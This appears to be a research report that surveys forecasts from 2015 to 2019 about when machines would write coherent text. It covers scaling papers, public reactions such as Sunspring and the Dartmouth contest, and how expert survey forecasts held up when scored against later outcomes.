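Jozefowicz and colleagues argued clearly for scale. They held that a very good model of human language would require large models, and thus large amounts of data, but they did not predict when one would exist. Noam Shazeer, one of the five researchers, also worked on the transformer the following year, so a researcher could believe in scale and still look for a better design.

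### One large network trained on reviews

Jozefowicz then worked with Radford and Sutskever at OpenAI on a network trained on connected text. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they used 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion characters. They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM for a month on four graphics processors. They chose this variant because it learned faster than a standard LSTM, so the design had again changed along with the size.

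The network predicted one character at a time, but one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On a standard set of movie reviews, this unit alone classified 92.3 percent correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative value, the network mostly wrote reviews with that sentiment. They described the unit as "just a scaled up example" of the cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found tracking quotation marks and line lengths.

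This result weakens the inference drawn in 2015. Extra size had mostly improved the local accuracy of a network trained on *War and Peace*, but a much larger network trained on far more text had learned to represent sentiment, an aspect of meaning that can hold for a whole review. The researchers said it was an open question why the network had learned sentiment so cleanly. Sentiment is also especially useful for predicting the text of a review, so other concepts might not appear as easily.

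The network's reviews were better than earlier character-level text, and some were coherent for three sentences. One praises a hammock that stays in place, keeps its shape and looks cute. Another keeps the same mood throughout but changes products. It starts with the look of a weapon, recommends the weapon to role-players, and ends by calling the product a "must watch" for men who love chess.

Radford and colleagues also found what they called a "capacity ceiling". When they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal representations of restaurant and business reviews, using ten thousand times as many labeled examples improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Part of the problem was that the network had been trained only on text about products. The researchers also suspected that processing text character by character made the network focus on the last few sentences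 of a long review.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* proposed improving the model "both in terms of architecture and size" and training it on a wider mix of text. In OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, Radford and his colleagues suspected that the model struggled to remember information over hundreds to thousands of steps. They thought that networks working on several time scales were worth trying and that further scaling might help too. Of the expectations in these papers, this was the closest to what happened, and Radford went on to lead the work on GPT-2. But it gave no date, and it grouped architecture, size and training text together as causes of improvement.

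### How fast error falls with more text

In December 2017, a group at Baidu published a way to put numbers on scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger portions of the same data, choosing the best network size for each portion. In language, translation, images and speech, the error followed a simple curve, a power law:

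$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, $\varepsilon$ is the error on new data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements. For language models, the error is the logarithm of perplexity. The exponent $\beta$ is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls as $m$ grows.

For models that predicted words, $\beta$ was about −0.066. Doubling the text lowers the error by about 4.5 percent, and using ten times as much lowers it by about 14 percent. Halving the error, if that is possible at all, would take almost 40,000 times as much text. Existing theory suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5, four times as much text would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

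The curve supports both optimism and pessimism about scale. Performance improved predictably as the amount of text grew several hundredfold, and ten times more text required only about five times more parameters. But each further improvement required multiplying the amount of text again.

Hestness and colleagues also tested design, by comparing LSTMs of two and four layers with another type of recurrent network. Changing the design moved the whole curve up or down but barely changed its slope. Because the curve was so shallow, a design that lowered the error by just 5 percent would help as much as slightly more than doubling the text. Hestness and colleagues wrote that improvements in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and described growth in data and computing power as the lower-risk route.

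All their language models were recurrent, so they could not know whether the slope would be the same for a transformer. They also trained their word-level models on the same shuffled sentences as Jozefowicz and colleagues. OpenAI later used the same general method to predict GPT-4's final error accurately from much smaller training runs, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

In 2017, the curve made it reasonable to expect steady improvement from scale, but it wasn't enough to predict when machines would write coherent paragraphs. A forecaster would also have needed to know how low the error has to be before paragraphs become coherent, which nobody had measured, and to guess how quickly laboratories would increase their text and computing power.

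### Reusing a word from far back

In May 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues returned to the problem that "Mary" had revealed. They measured how far back an LSTM used its context and tested whether it could reuse a specific word it had already read. For this test, they separated words that had appeared within the previous 50 words from those that had appeared only further back, and deleted the earlier occurrences.

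Deleting a word's earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9 percent when the word had appeared recently, so the network had been relying on them. For words that had appeared only further back, deleting the occurrences raised perplexity by just 2 percent, while deleting all of the distant text raised it by 12 percent. The LSTM was predicting these words from the general topic and hardly used their earlier occurrences. In a story, such a model might retain that a character has a sister but not the sister's name.

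They then added a cache that stores the network's state at each earlier word. It compares the current state with the stored ones and makes a word more likely if the states match, which is a simple form of attention to the network's own text. The cache helped most with words that had appeared only far back, where the LSTM was weakest. Without it, perplexity on those words was 28 percent higher on newspaper text and 53 percent higher on Wikipedia.

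Larger LSTMs had used no more distant context than smaller ones, so this result favored design over size, at least with such small training sets. But the cache made predictions worse for 36 percent of the words in the newspaper text and 20 percent in Wikipedia. These words had not appeared before, so the cache could not copy them. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested letting the model ignore the cache when confidence was low. Training a transformer adjusts how much weight it gives earlier words, so it can learn when to ignore them.

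## What writers, journalists and forecasters outside the laboratories expected

Most people outside the laboratories had only samples of text to go on, often the funniest ones, rather than error counts or scaling curves. Between 2015 and 2017, one forum user thought human-level AI might be near, while a screenwriters' blog ruled out a machine screenwriter "in this lifetime". Almost nobody gave a date, and few named a cause. Opinions ranged widely, but these comments don't show how common each one was, because they come only from people who chose to write about the subject.

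### A forum's reaction to Karpathy's samples

In June 2015, a user of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI, linked to Karpathy's blog post and wrote that its success "implies that strong AI may be near". Strong AI usually means a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence. Most replies in the thread, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, were objections.

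One commenter noted that Karpathy had written in 2012 that human-level intelligence was "really, really far away". In reply, another cited Karpathy's earlier prediction about a machine learning benchmark as a reminder that experts can underestimate progress as easily as overestimate it.

A third commenter came closest to naming a cause, saying that simple techniques with a lot of computing power were working on many different problems. On a generous reading, this could mean that general intelligence was easier to build than people had thought. But the commenter said that Karpathy's post was not itself a step towards general intelligence, and that because the techniques were already well known, it should only change the minds of readers who had missed the earlier work.

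The commenters also argued about the generated Linux code. One worried that a program able to write text might write code, and eventually rewrite its own. Another answered that the samples only looked like code and were little better than a counting program's. A third made the same point as Goldberg about brackets and indentation, but agreed that the network understood the code no better than a counting program would.

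One participant doubted that the samples could settle the matter. The network had been trained on a long stream of code but never on what happened when the code ran, and a person who knew nothing about programming might not learn much more than the network did from the same material. The participant thought it would be better to ask the network for a program with specified properties than to make it "hallucinate" and debate how realistic the results looked. The same criticism could be made of the prose samples. Most demonstrations of the time gave the network no task it could clearly fail.

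### The Dartmouth contest for machine-written stories

In July 2015, Ramer (2015) reported in *Dartmouth contests showcase computer-generated creativity* that Dartmouth College was looking for programs that could write "human-quality" short stories and sonnets. If a majority of judges took a program's work for a person's, its makers would win $5,000. Dan Rockmore, the mathematician who had the idea, gave no forecast. He said people always say that a computer couldn't write a beautiful love sonnet, "but could they?"

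Casey and Rockmore (2016), in *Looking for art in artificial intelligence*, explained the rules of a contest for story-writing programs shortly before the judging. Each program would receive a noun phrase such as "dog" or "cheese grater" and had to write a story from it. Ideally, it could write any number of different stories from the same phrase, so entrants couldn't rely on one polished text. The judges would read the machine's stories mixed with human ones and label each as human or machine.

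The organizers had expected dozens of entries in each category, according to Dartmouth's *Can Robot Artists Create Human-Quality Work?* (2016), but only three story programs and two sonnet programs arrived. Casey and Rockmore were also surprised that no company seemed to have entered, since several already produced earnings reports and sports summaries by machine.

No program passed. Dartmouth's *Competition Results!* (2016) records that three judges each read eight stories by people and three by machines, and that one machine story fooled one judge. The sonnet judges made no mistakes. The only prize for stories, a second prize of $1,000, went to Judy Malloy for a program that randomly arranged pre-written sentences into paragraphs. That method guarantees good sentences but leaves the connections between them largely to chance.

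"Narrative is still really difficult," Rockmore said afterwards in Seven Days' *AI Rocks Music but Literature Not So Much*. He thought it was relatively easy to build simple narratives from a formula, as programs already did when they turned baseball scores into game summaries, but that anyone who tried to create a character people care about, or to diagram a narrative logically, would quickly get stuck. The sonnet programs handled the form well and even used near rhymes, but one judge, the radio journalist Robert Siegel, said the poems "didn't seem to be about anything".

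For 2017, Rockmore changed the story task so that a program would get the first 1,000 to 2,000 words of a story and write an ending of 300 to 500 words. Nobody entered, "due to category difficulty", according to Dartmouth's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017). OpenAI later demonstrated GPT-2 on a similar task, continuing a text that a person had started.

The contest is weak evidence about what the best systems of 2016 could do. It drew only three story programs, and because no companies entered, it probably didn't test anything as large as Google's LSTMs, which could already write fluent single sentences. The judges also applied a strict standard. Rockmore told the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2016) that they "were hunting for machines", unlike someone reading the poem in a greeting card. The lack of entries does suggest that programmers found the task hard or unrewarding,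 but we can't tell which.

The organizers stayed optimistic despite the poor results. Rockmore and Casey told the newspaper it was only a matter of time before computers generated what people read, with the programmer as the artist. Asked in effect whether an algorithm could match all the nuance of a story, Casey said "Maybe", and hoped the contest would encourage better algorithms. Inverse's *Algorithms can learn the rules of music* reported that neither man doubted that beauty could be programmed. They gave no timeframe, and the only cause of progress either suggested was better algorithms.

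Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies how people relate to technology, questioned the whole project. "Poetry needs to come from the experience of human meaning," she told the Gazette. Graves had made a similar point in 2013 about machines with no experience of the world. Turkle's objection was about where a poem comes from. It didn't rule out a machine poem that fooled every judge, and it would still apply to one.

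### *Sunspring* and the people who reviewed it

In June 2016, a nine-minute science fiction film called *Sunspring* appeared online. The director Oscar Sharp had shot it a few weeks earlier for a 48-hour film contest. An LSTM wrote the script. Ross Goodwin, a former ghostwriter who had just finished a degree at New York University, had trained it on dozens of screenplays.

Goodwin had more practical experience with these networks than most of the commentators. In an essay that March, Goodwin (2016) wrote that Karpathy's Shakespeare had left him underwhelmed, because a counting program seemed to do about as well. He changed his mind after the university gave him access to its supercomputer. Code that used less memory then let him increase his networks from 20–25 million parameters to 80–85 million, and he called the first results "stunning". The output read more like prose and was "somewhat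 cohesive". But he had also changed the training text, to about 45 percent poetry, 45 percent prose and 10 percent dictionary definitions, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone.

Goodwin had also noticed that when he gave one of his networks the caption of a photograph to continue, the text strayed far from the caption after a few lines. To keep it on topic, he fed in the same caption several times at different temperatures and joined the results, which varied the wording but not the subject. Lipton's beer reviews had relied on a similar method. In both cases a person supplied the subject repeatedly because the network didn't reliably stay on it.

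He gave no date for anything better, and he didn't expect machines to take over from writers. He compared them to pianos and pens, and wrote, "My ambition is to augment our creativity, not to replace it." This describes what he wanted to build more than what he thought would become possible.

The film needed the same kind of human help. According to Ars Technica, which hosted the premiere, the network couldn't learn characters' names, so Goodwin replaced them with single letters in the training scripts. The screenplay it generated had two characters called H, so Sharp renamed one of them H2. The actors read the script as a love triangle, although little in the lines suggested one. Sharp concluded that years of watching films had trained everyone to see such patterns.

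*Sunspring* reached the top ten out of hundreds of entries, but this is weak evidence that the script was good. According to Slate (2016), the film succeeded in spite of it. The article in Ars Technica was more generous to the technology, explaining that an LSTM works with much longer strings of letters than a counting program and is therefore better at predicting "whole paragraphs". Predicting each next letter of a paragraph is much easier than writing a coherent one, but readers could easily have concluded from the article that coherent paragraphs were close.

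Gizmodo also ran a short notice, as did the technology blog Six Colors in *Sci-fi short film written by an AI* (2016). New Atlas drew its own lesson from the film. ScreenCraft, an organization for screenwriters, posted a longer response, which HuffPost republished. The following April, the novelist and law professor Stephen L. Carter reviewed a second film by Sharp and Goodwin in Bloomberg View's *Coming to the Multiplex* (2017).

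| Where | What machines would not do yet | Horizon | Obstacle named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate | Win Academy Awards | Not "any time soon" | Choppy dialogue, no story |
| Gizmodo | Write the next Hollywood blockbuster | Not "just yet" | The script makes no sense |
| Six Colors | Take writers' jobs | "At least a little ways off" | The script is incomprehensible |
| New Atlas | Write a decent or even coherent film | "A long way" | Stories are harder than music or pictures |
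| HuffPost | Do what a living screenwriter does | "At least not in this lifetime" | Nobody knows how a mind combines what it has taken in |
| Bloomberg View | Put creative writers out of business | Not "any time soon" | Machines can't tell a good story yet |

Only the New Atlas forecast is directly about coherence, and even that concerns a whole film. The others are about awards, jobs or professional skill, which a machine could fail to achieve for decades while writing coherent paragraphs. The opinions also aren't independent, because five of the six were reactions to the same nine-minute film. Their agreement that the script made no sense is mainly evidence about that script.

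ScreenCraft was the only one of these commentators to consider whether improving the same system would be enough, and it concluded that it would not. It argued that researchers might multiply the system's abilities, fine-tune it and expand on it, but that success depended on how a writer brings information together, and scientists would first have to discover the root of that "magic". This is a causal claim, and it implies that scale alone would not be enough. But ScreenCraft didn't say what the magic consists of, so it is hard to know what result short of an excellent screenplay would count against the claim.

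Carter was more hopeful. He called the algorithm crude but thought "we may be looking at the future", partly because a Google network had learned from romance novels to fill in the sentences between two given ones. The sentences in his example fit together, mostly because they describe no events. Somebody is silent for a moment, it is quiet for a moment, and there is a pause.

He was also impressed by Heliograf, the Washington Post's program for short election and Olympics reports, and found its reports almost indistinguishable from those of the paper's staff. But by Rockmore's account, programs could already produce such routine reports from a formula, so the quality of Heliograf's reports was poor evidence about when a network would write well on any subject it was given.

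Some journalists who found the current output bad still assumed that machines would eventually succeed. In Nextgov's *A Computer Tried (and Failed) to Write This Article* (2016), a reporter who had Google's help with the attempt supposed that a robot was "eventually going to take my job anyway". The remark was half a joke, and it can't be proved wrong because it gave no date.

### Hanson on how much talk needs understanding

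Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked how much understanding human writing requires. If it requires little, a machine could write fairly well without any. In *Better Babblers*, Hanson (2017) described writing as knowing which words go together. A writer chooses a first word, then a second that fits the first, then a third that fits both, and so on. He called these levels of knowledge correlation orders. The same idea applies to larger units, since the type of one sentence or chapter affects what type should come next.

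According to Hanson, the lowest orders are easy because a program can count how often words occur together in a large collection of text, as Goldberg's program did with letters. Simple statistical models can estimate somewhat higher orders. Recent machine learning could estimate the next set, given enough data (roughly ten million examples per category, he had heard). He thought estimating these orders was enough for many games, for physical tasks that a computer can simulate exactly, and for some kinds of translation.

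Elsewhere, Hanson thought simple correlations were far from enough. Part of what people know consists of "deep" structures, which produce very high-order correlations that a long list of simple ones can't replace. Hanson, a professor for 18 years, said most of his students didn't learn the deep structure either. They knew which words tend to go together and which combinations sound good, but when the deep answer to an exam question differed from the one these associations suggested, most got it wrong.

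He called talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling" and included a good deal of human speech in that category, such as polite conversation, inspirational lectures and pundits discussing quantum mechanics. He thought babbling has some meaning but often leads an ignorant audience to overestimate the understanding behind it.

He therefore expected machines to get better at babbling and to imitate weak student essays, so schools would have to work harder to stop students from using the machines. People would respond by talking in ways machines couldn't copy. They might make deeper sense, develop very distinctive personal styles, or use the ironic insider talk of small groups, where fashions might change too fast for a machine to have enough data.

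Hanson gave no date. He said only that progress would come "slowly", both in statistics and machine learning and in the babbling that would improve as a result. He attributed the improvement to those two fields and to large amounts of data, and didn't single out bigger networks or a new architecture.

It is unclear which side of his line a coherent paragraph falls on. Even a weak student essay usually stays on its subject and doesn't mix up its characters, so he would probably have expected a good babbler to do the same. But keeping track of people can require connecting words dozens of words apart, as in the LAMBADA passage about Gabriel, which looks more like a high-order correlation. Predicting what kind of sentence comes next might keep a text on its subject without keeping its facts straight.

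Hanson disagreed with Sutskever's group about what better prediction would eventually require. Sutskever and colleagues had argued that at some point a network could improve only by understanding more of the text. On that view, a network might learn the deep structures because they help it predict. Hanson granted that more data and better methods would capture higher-order correlations, but he treated deep knowledge as separate and didn't discuss whether training on enough text could produce it. His exam question suggests a way to test a machine for such knowledge, by asking it something where the familiar combination of words gives the wrong answer.

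### Asking for a deadline

The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, announced an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued against waiting for a clear signal that general AI was close before preparing for it. Yudkowsky also doubted that most confident claims that AI was near or far came from any model of how machine learning would progress.

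Yudkowsky described a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that general AI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very sure AI would not achieve within two years.

An answer has to name something specific, set a deadline and express confidence. Asking for the least impressive accomplishment also rules out safe answers. A reviewer could confidently say that no computer would win an Academy Award by 2018, but this would reveal almost nothing about how well the reviewer expected computers to write ordinary paragraphs. For anyone answering when the essay came out, the two years would have ended in October 2019, eight months after GPT-2's release.

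The question leaves out causes, and Yudkowsky's essay was about general intelligence, so it adds no forecast about prose. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed asking machine learning researchers the same question in surveys, so that someone could later compare their answers with what had happened.

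## The 2016 survey of researchers and how its writing forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky wanted experts to name a specific task and a deadline. More than a year before his essay, a team of forecasters had asked hundreds of machine learning researchers for dates on 32 specific tasks, including two writing tasks. Their answers are the best numerical forecasts of machine writing from the period that include dates. The researchers collectively gave even odds that a machine would write a good high-school essay by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. Machines could write such an essay at least three years before 2026.

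### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between May and June 2016, 352 responded, about one in five. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely to take part. On average, respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for a sample of nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues called these differences small. Seniority and citations also didn't predict when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task.

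To keep the survey short, each person got four of the 32 tasks at random, so only 42 people gave forecasts for the essay and 27 for the bestseller.

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the exact questions on its page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The essay task was to produce a history essay that would earn high marks in a high-school class and that plagiarism detectors would not flag. The example question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" The other task was to write "a novel or short story good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list.

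Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Logically, both groups were estimating points on the same curve of probability over time.

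### What the researchers answered

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who reanalyzed the answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the full spread. Half of all answers lie between the two quartiles. These are the answers to the "when" question, in years from 2016, from 20 people for the essay and 15 for the bestseller:

| Task and chance | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
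|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10% | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Essay, 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Essay, 90% | 2 | 7.8 | 15 | 26.2 | 30 |
| Bestseller, 10% | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Bestseller, 50% | 10 | 12.5 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Bestseller, 90% | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 190 |

And these are the answers to the "how likely" question, from 22 people for the essay and 12 for the bestseller:

| Task and horizon | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
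|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 10 years | 0% | 12% | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Essay, 20 years | 10% | 40% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| Essay, 50 years | 20% | 76% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Bestseller, 10 years | 0% | 1% | 1% | 41% | 70% |
| Bestseller, 20 years | 0% | 9% | 20% | 52% | 80% |
| Bestseller, 50 years | 0% | 20% | 62% | 83% | 100% |

The researchers disagreed widely. One gave even odds of a good essay within 1 year, and another gave even odds within 20 years. For the bestseller, one gave a 70 percent chance within 10 years, while another gave no chance within 50.

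The form of the question mattered about as much. The median respondent asked "when" gave a 50 percent chance of the essay by 2023, while the median chance among those asked "how likely" didn't reach 50 percent until 2036. Grace and colleagues found such a gap in all of their forecasting questions, and they averaged the two forms because nobody knew which gives better forecasts.

To get a single date, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. That was 9.6 years away for the essay (2026) and 33 for the bestseller (2049). Neither date is the median respondent's answer, and there is a lot of uncertainty around both. Using the same method, Zhang and colleagues found that the chance of a machine-written essay reached 25 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2038. For the bestseller, those years were 2030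 and 2089.

The survey's summary overstates the forecasts. It lists writing essays and bestsellers among activities in which AI "will outperform humans", but respondents had considered only an essay that earns high grades and a book good enough to make a bestseller list.

### From an essay to a paragraph

The survey didn't ask researchers about a coherent paragraph, but their forecasts for a good history essay imply a minimum probability for one. Such an essay consists of coherent paragraphs and also needs correct facts, an argument and an answer to the question. A machine that can write the essay can therefore write a paragraph, so the paragraph must be at least as likely as the essay by any given date. Someone who gave even odds of the essay by 2026 should have given at least even odds of a paragraph by then.

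How much earlier respondents expected coherent paragraphs depends on how much harder they thought the essay was, which the survey doesn't show. Someone who answered 2026 for the essay might have expected coherent paragraphs in 2017 or in 2025. The forecast is consistent with GPT-2's release in February 2019 but didn't predict it.

At least half of the "when" group gave the essay a 10 percent chance or better within two years, and at least a quarter gave it even odds within four. Coherent machine-written paragraphs in early 2019 shouldn't have greatly surprised these people. The definition of "feasible" also makes the event up to a year earlier. OpenAI showed such paragraphs in February 2019, so a leading laboratory could probably have started on them in 2018 and succeeded within a year.

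Writing a bestseller is even further from writing a coherent paragraph. A novel has to keep its people and events straight over hundreds of pages, and people have to want to buy it, which also depends on publicity and the author's name. The researchers thought it was about as distant as matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest, which they forecast would take 33.8 years. The bestseller forecast implies a latest date of 2049 for coherent paragraphs, which adds nothing because the essay forecast already implies 2026.

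### Levermore's scoring

Patrick Levermore (2023), then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked how the forecasts for all 32 tasks had turned out by February 2023. He used only the "when" answers, because the shortest horizon in the other question, ten years, had not yet passed. About six and a half years had gone by since the survey. He allowed one year for the delay between a task becoming feasible and somebody publicly doing it, so he used the chance that the median answers implied after five and a half years.

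He then calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how good probability forecasts are. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it:

$$(p - o)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For the essay task, the median forecasts were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 50 percent chance within seven. Levermore used the probability for the latest date that had passed, so the forecast counted as 10 percent. He judged that no machine had yet done the task, which gives a score of (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If he had judged that one had, the score would have been (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

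Overall, the researchers scored 0.19 in his original version and 0.21 after he changed two verdicts in response to comments. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, and answering at random 0.33. He judged that machines had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, close to the roughly nine that the researchers' answers implied.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold overall. Making every forecast 1.5 times as far away worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and making every forecast 1.5 times closer worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. Randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had predicted both the overall speed of progress and the order of the tasks fairly well.

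This supports the researchers less than it seems to, because a forecaster who knew only how many of the 32 tasks would be done, 10, and not which ones, could answer 31 percent every time and also score about 0.21. The rounding also matters, because many answers were exactly 5 or 10 years, so a small shift moves several of them past the five-and-a-half-year mark at once. Levermore thought that rounding down was unfair to the researchers, but it hurts their score only on the tasks that machines achieved and can only help on the other 22. For the essay, which he judged unachieved, a straight line between the two marks gives a chance of about 38 percent, which would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.01.

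More importantly for writing, the overall score averages errors in opposite directions. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. A shift could therefore have improved the forecasts about text even if it made the forecasts worse overall.

### The dispute over the essay

The verdict on the essay surprised several readers. One commenter noted that writing high-school essays was a central use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Levermore replied that if a fully machine-written essay had earned high marks, somebody would probably have said so publicly by then, and he couldn't find a case. He had found a history teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less, and a university essay on social policy that barely passed, helped by hand-picked paragraphs.

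Another reader then pointed him to an account of much better essays by the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Levermore agreed that these met the standard. He left his table unchanged because he considered the chatbot too recent for his February cutoff, but accepted that counting it would be reasonable, since OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model earlier. Counting it raises the researchers' score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Shifting all the dates by a factor of 1.5 in either direction would still have given a worse score, 0.29.

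The readers had the stronger argument, given the definition of "feasible". If a chatbot could write the essay in early 2023, then at some point in 2022 a leading laboratory could have achieved this within a year.

Other verdicts were just as debatable. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that machines had completed the task of writing Python code to sort a list, because the question allowed the system only a description of a sorted list and some examples, and the language models of the time had trained on large amounts of existing code. Levermore took the restriction to apply only after training and counted the task as done. Reversing that verdict would improve the score by about 0.025, as much as reversing the verdict on the essay would worsen it. With only 32 tasks, a few such judgments can move the score from respectable to mediocre.

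Zhang and colleagues had applied a much stricter standard a year earlier. They counted only two of the 2016 tasks, one in poker and one in Atari games, as achieved by January 2022, while the forecasts implied about four. They noted that recent language models might already be able to write the essay, but knew of nobody who had tested this.

### Forecasts after GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in the autumn of 2019, seven months after GPT-2's release, with researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They based their forecasts on 296 responses. They also made the writing tasks harder. The essay now had to be ten pages long and for a college class, the book had to be a novel that actually reached the best-seller list, and both had to be "achieved and made public" instead of just feasible.

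| Even odds by, using the 2016 method | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2026.0 | 2026.3 |
| Bestseller | 2049.5 | 2034.8 |

The bestseller forecast moved almost 15 years closer, despite wording that made the task harder. Zhang and colleagues report a larger change, from 2059 to 2034, because they combined the individual answers differently. By their method, the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with 27 answers in 2016 and 35 in 2019.

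The forecast date for the essay hardly changed, so the researchers had probably become more optimistic, since they were now forecasting a harder essay. But the two forms of the question gave conflicting results. Among people who answered "when", the median time to even odds rose from 7 years to 10, which moved the date from 2023 to 2029. Among people who answered "how likely", the median chance within ten years rose from 25 to 85 percent. Part of that rise may come from the choice of horizons, since ten years was the shortest of the three offered in 2016 but the longest in 2019, after one and five years.

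Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016. Seven of them gave forecasts for the essay task both times, and their combined date moved from 2026 to 2034 or 2035. The sample is too small to show much, particularly as the task had changed, but there is no sign that GPT-2 made them expect good essays sooner.

In later surveys, researchers expected a machine-written bestseller sooner. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a forecast of about 2038 in the 2022 survey and about 2030 in the next one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran that next survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and got 2,778 responses (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the bestseller forecast moved by about six years, a clear change according to their statistical test. The essay forecast moved by only about one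 year, which could be chance.

The forecast for the essay task had little room to change, because by October 2023 machines could already write the essay. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not they thought machines had achieved it, and asked how many years remained. One of Levermore's commenters noticed the same problem in the 2022 data, where researchers put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months, and therefore suspected that the 2016 group's decent score had been luck. Levermore agreed that the 2022 respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments. Some of them may have assumed that machines could not yet do the tasks they were asked to forecast.

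### Where the two tasks stand now

Language models have improved enormously since early 2023 and can now easily write a good essay on the whaling question. If the task became feasible in 2022, as the Bing essays suggest, the combined forecast of 2026 was about four years too late. The median forecast was 2023 in the "when" group, only one year late, and 2036 in the "how likely" group, fourteen years late. How good these researchers look as forecasters of machine writing therefore depends mostly on which question they were asked.

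The bestseller forecast is harder to judge. The 2016 wording requires only a book good enough for the list, so the task could be feasible even if no machine-written book has appeared there. Conversely, a book could reach the list because of publicity about its machine author or heavy editing by a person. Forecasters who surveyed AI experts in 2025 still placed Pulitzer-worthy novels in a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Many bestsellers would never win a Pulitzer, so the standard is different, but this suggests the forecasters didn't think AI could already write first-rate fiction. The forecast date of 2049 is still more than two decades away, so for now it could only prove too late. By 2023, researchers expected the bestseller about 19 years sooner.

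### Dates without reasons

The survey can't show whether these researchers expected progress to come from larger networks or a new design, because nobody asked them why they chose their dates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier bestseller date in the 2019 survey may have reflected advances from transformers, but this is their interpretation, not something respondents told them.

The most relevant question in the 2016 survey was about AI in general. According to AI Impacts, respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if one input had been smaller. The median answers were 50 percent less if computing costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, 50 percent less with half as much progress in algorithms, and 40 percent less with half as much effort on training data. About 60 to 70 people answered each part.

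In these answers, researchers gave computing power and new ideas equal credit for past progress across the whole field, including image recognition and games. A researcher could hold that view and still believe that coherent machine writing required a better network, or a bigger one. We can't tell from the answers what researchers expected to improve machine writing, so this report scores the 2016 forecasts only on timing.

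## What the transformers of 2018 and 2019 produced

In February 2019, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but it often took several tries to get a good one. It stayed on topic much better than it kept its facts straight. A transformer at Google had written coherent paragraphs a year earlier, but only when it could draw on human-written documents.

### Wikipedia articles from source documents

In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (January 2018), Liu, Saleh and colleagues trained transformers to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title and a collection of web pages. The collection included the pages that the article cited and the top ten search results for its section titles, but not the article itself or any near copies. A simple program ranked the paragraphs by how well they matched the title. The transformer then generated the text from the highest-ranked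 paragraphs, using up to 11,000 tokens in the longest experiments.

The original transformer had one part for reading a sentence and another for writing its translation. Liu and colleagues dropped the reading part and joined the sources and the article into one long sequence, so the network only had to predict the next token. GPT-2 also has only the writing part.

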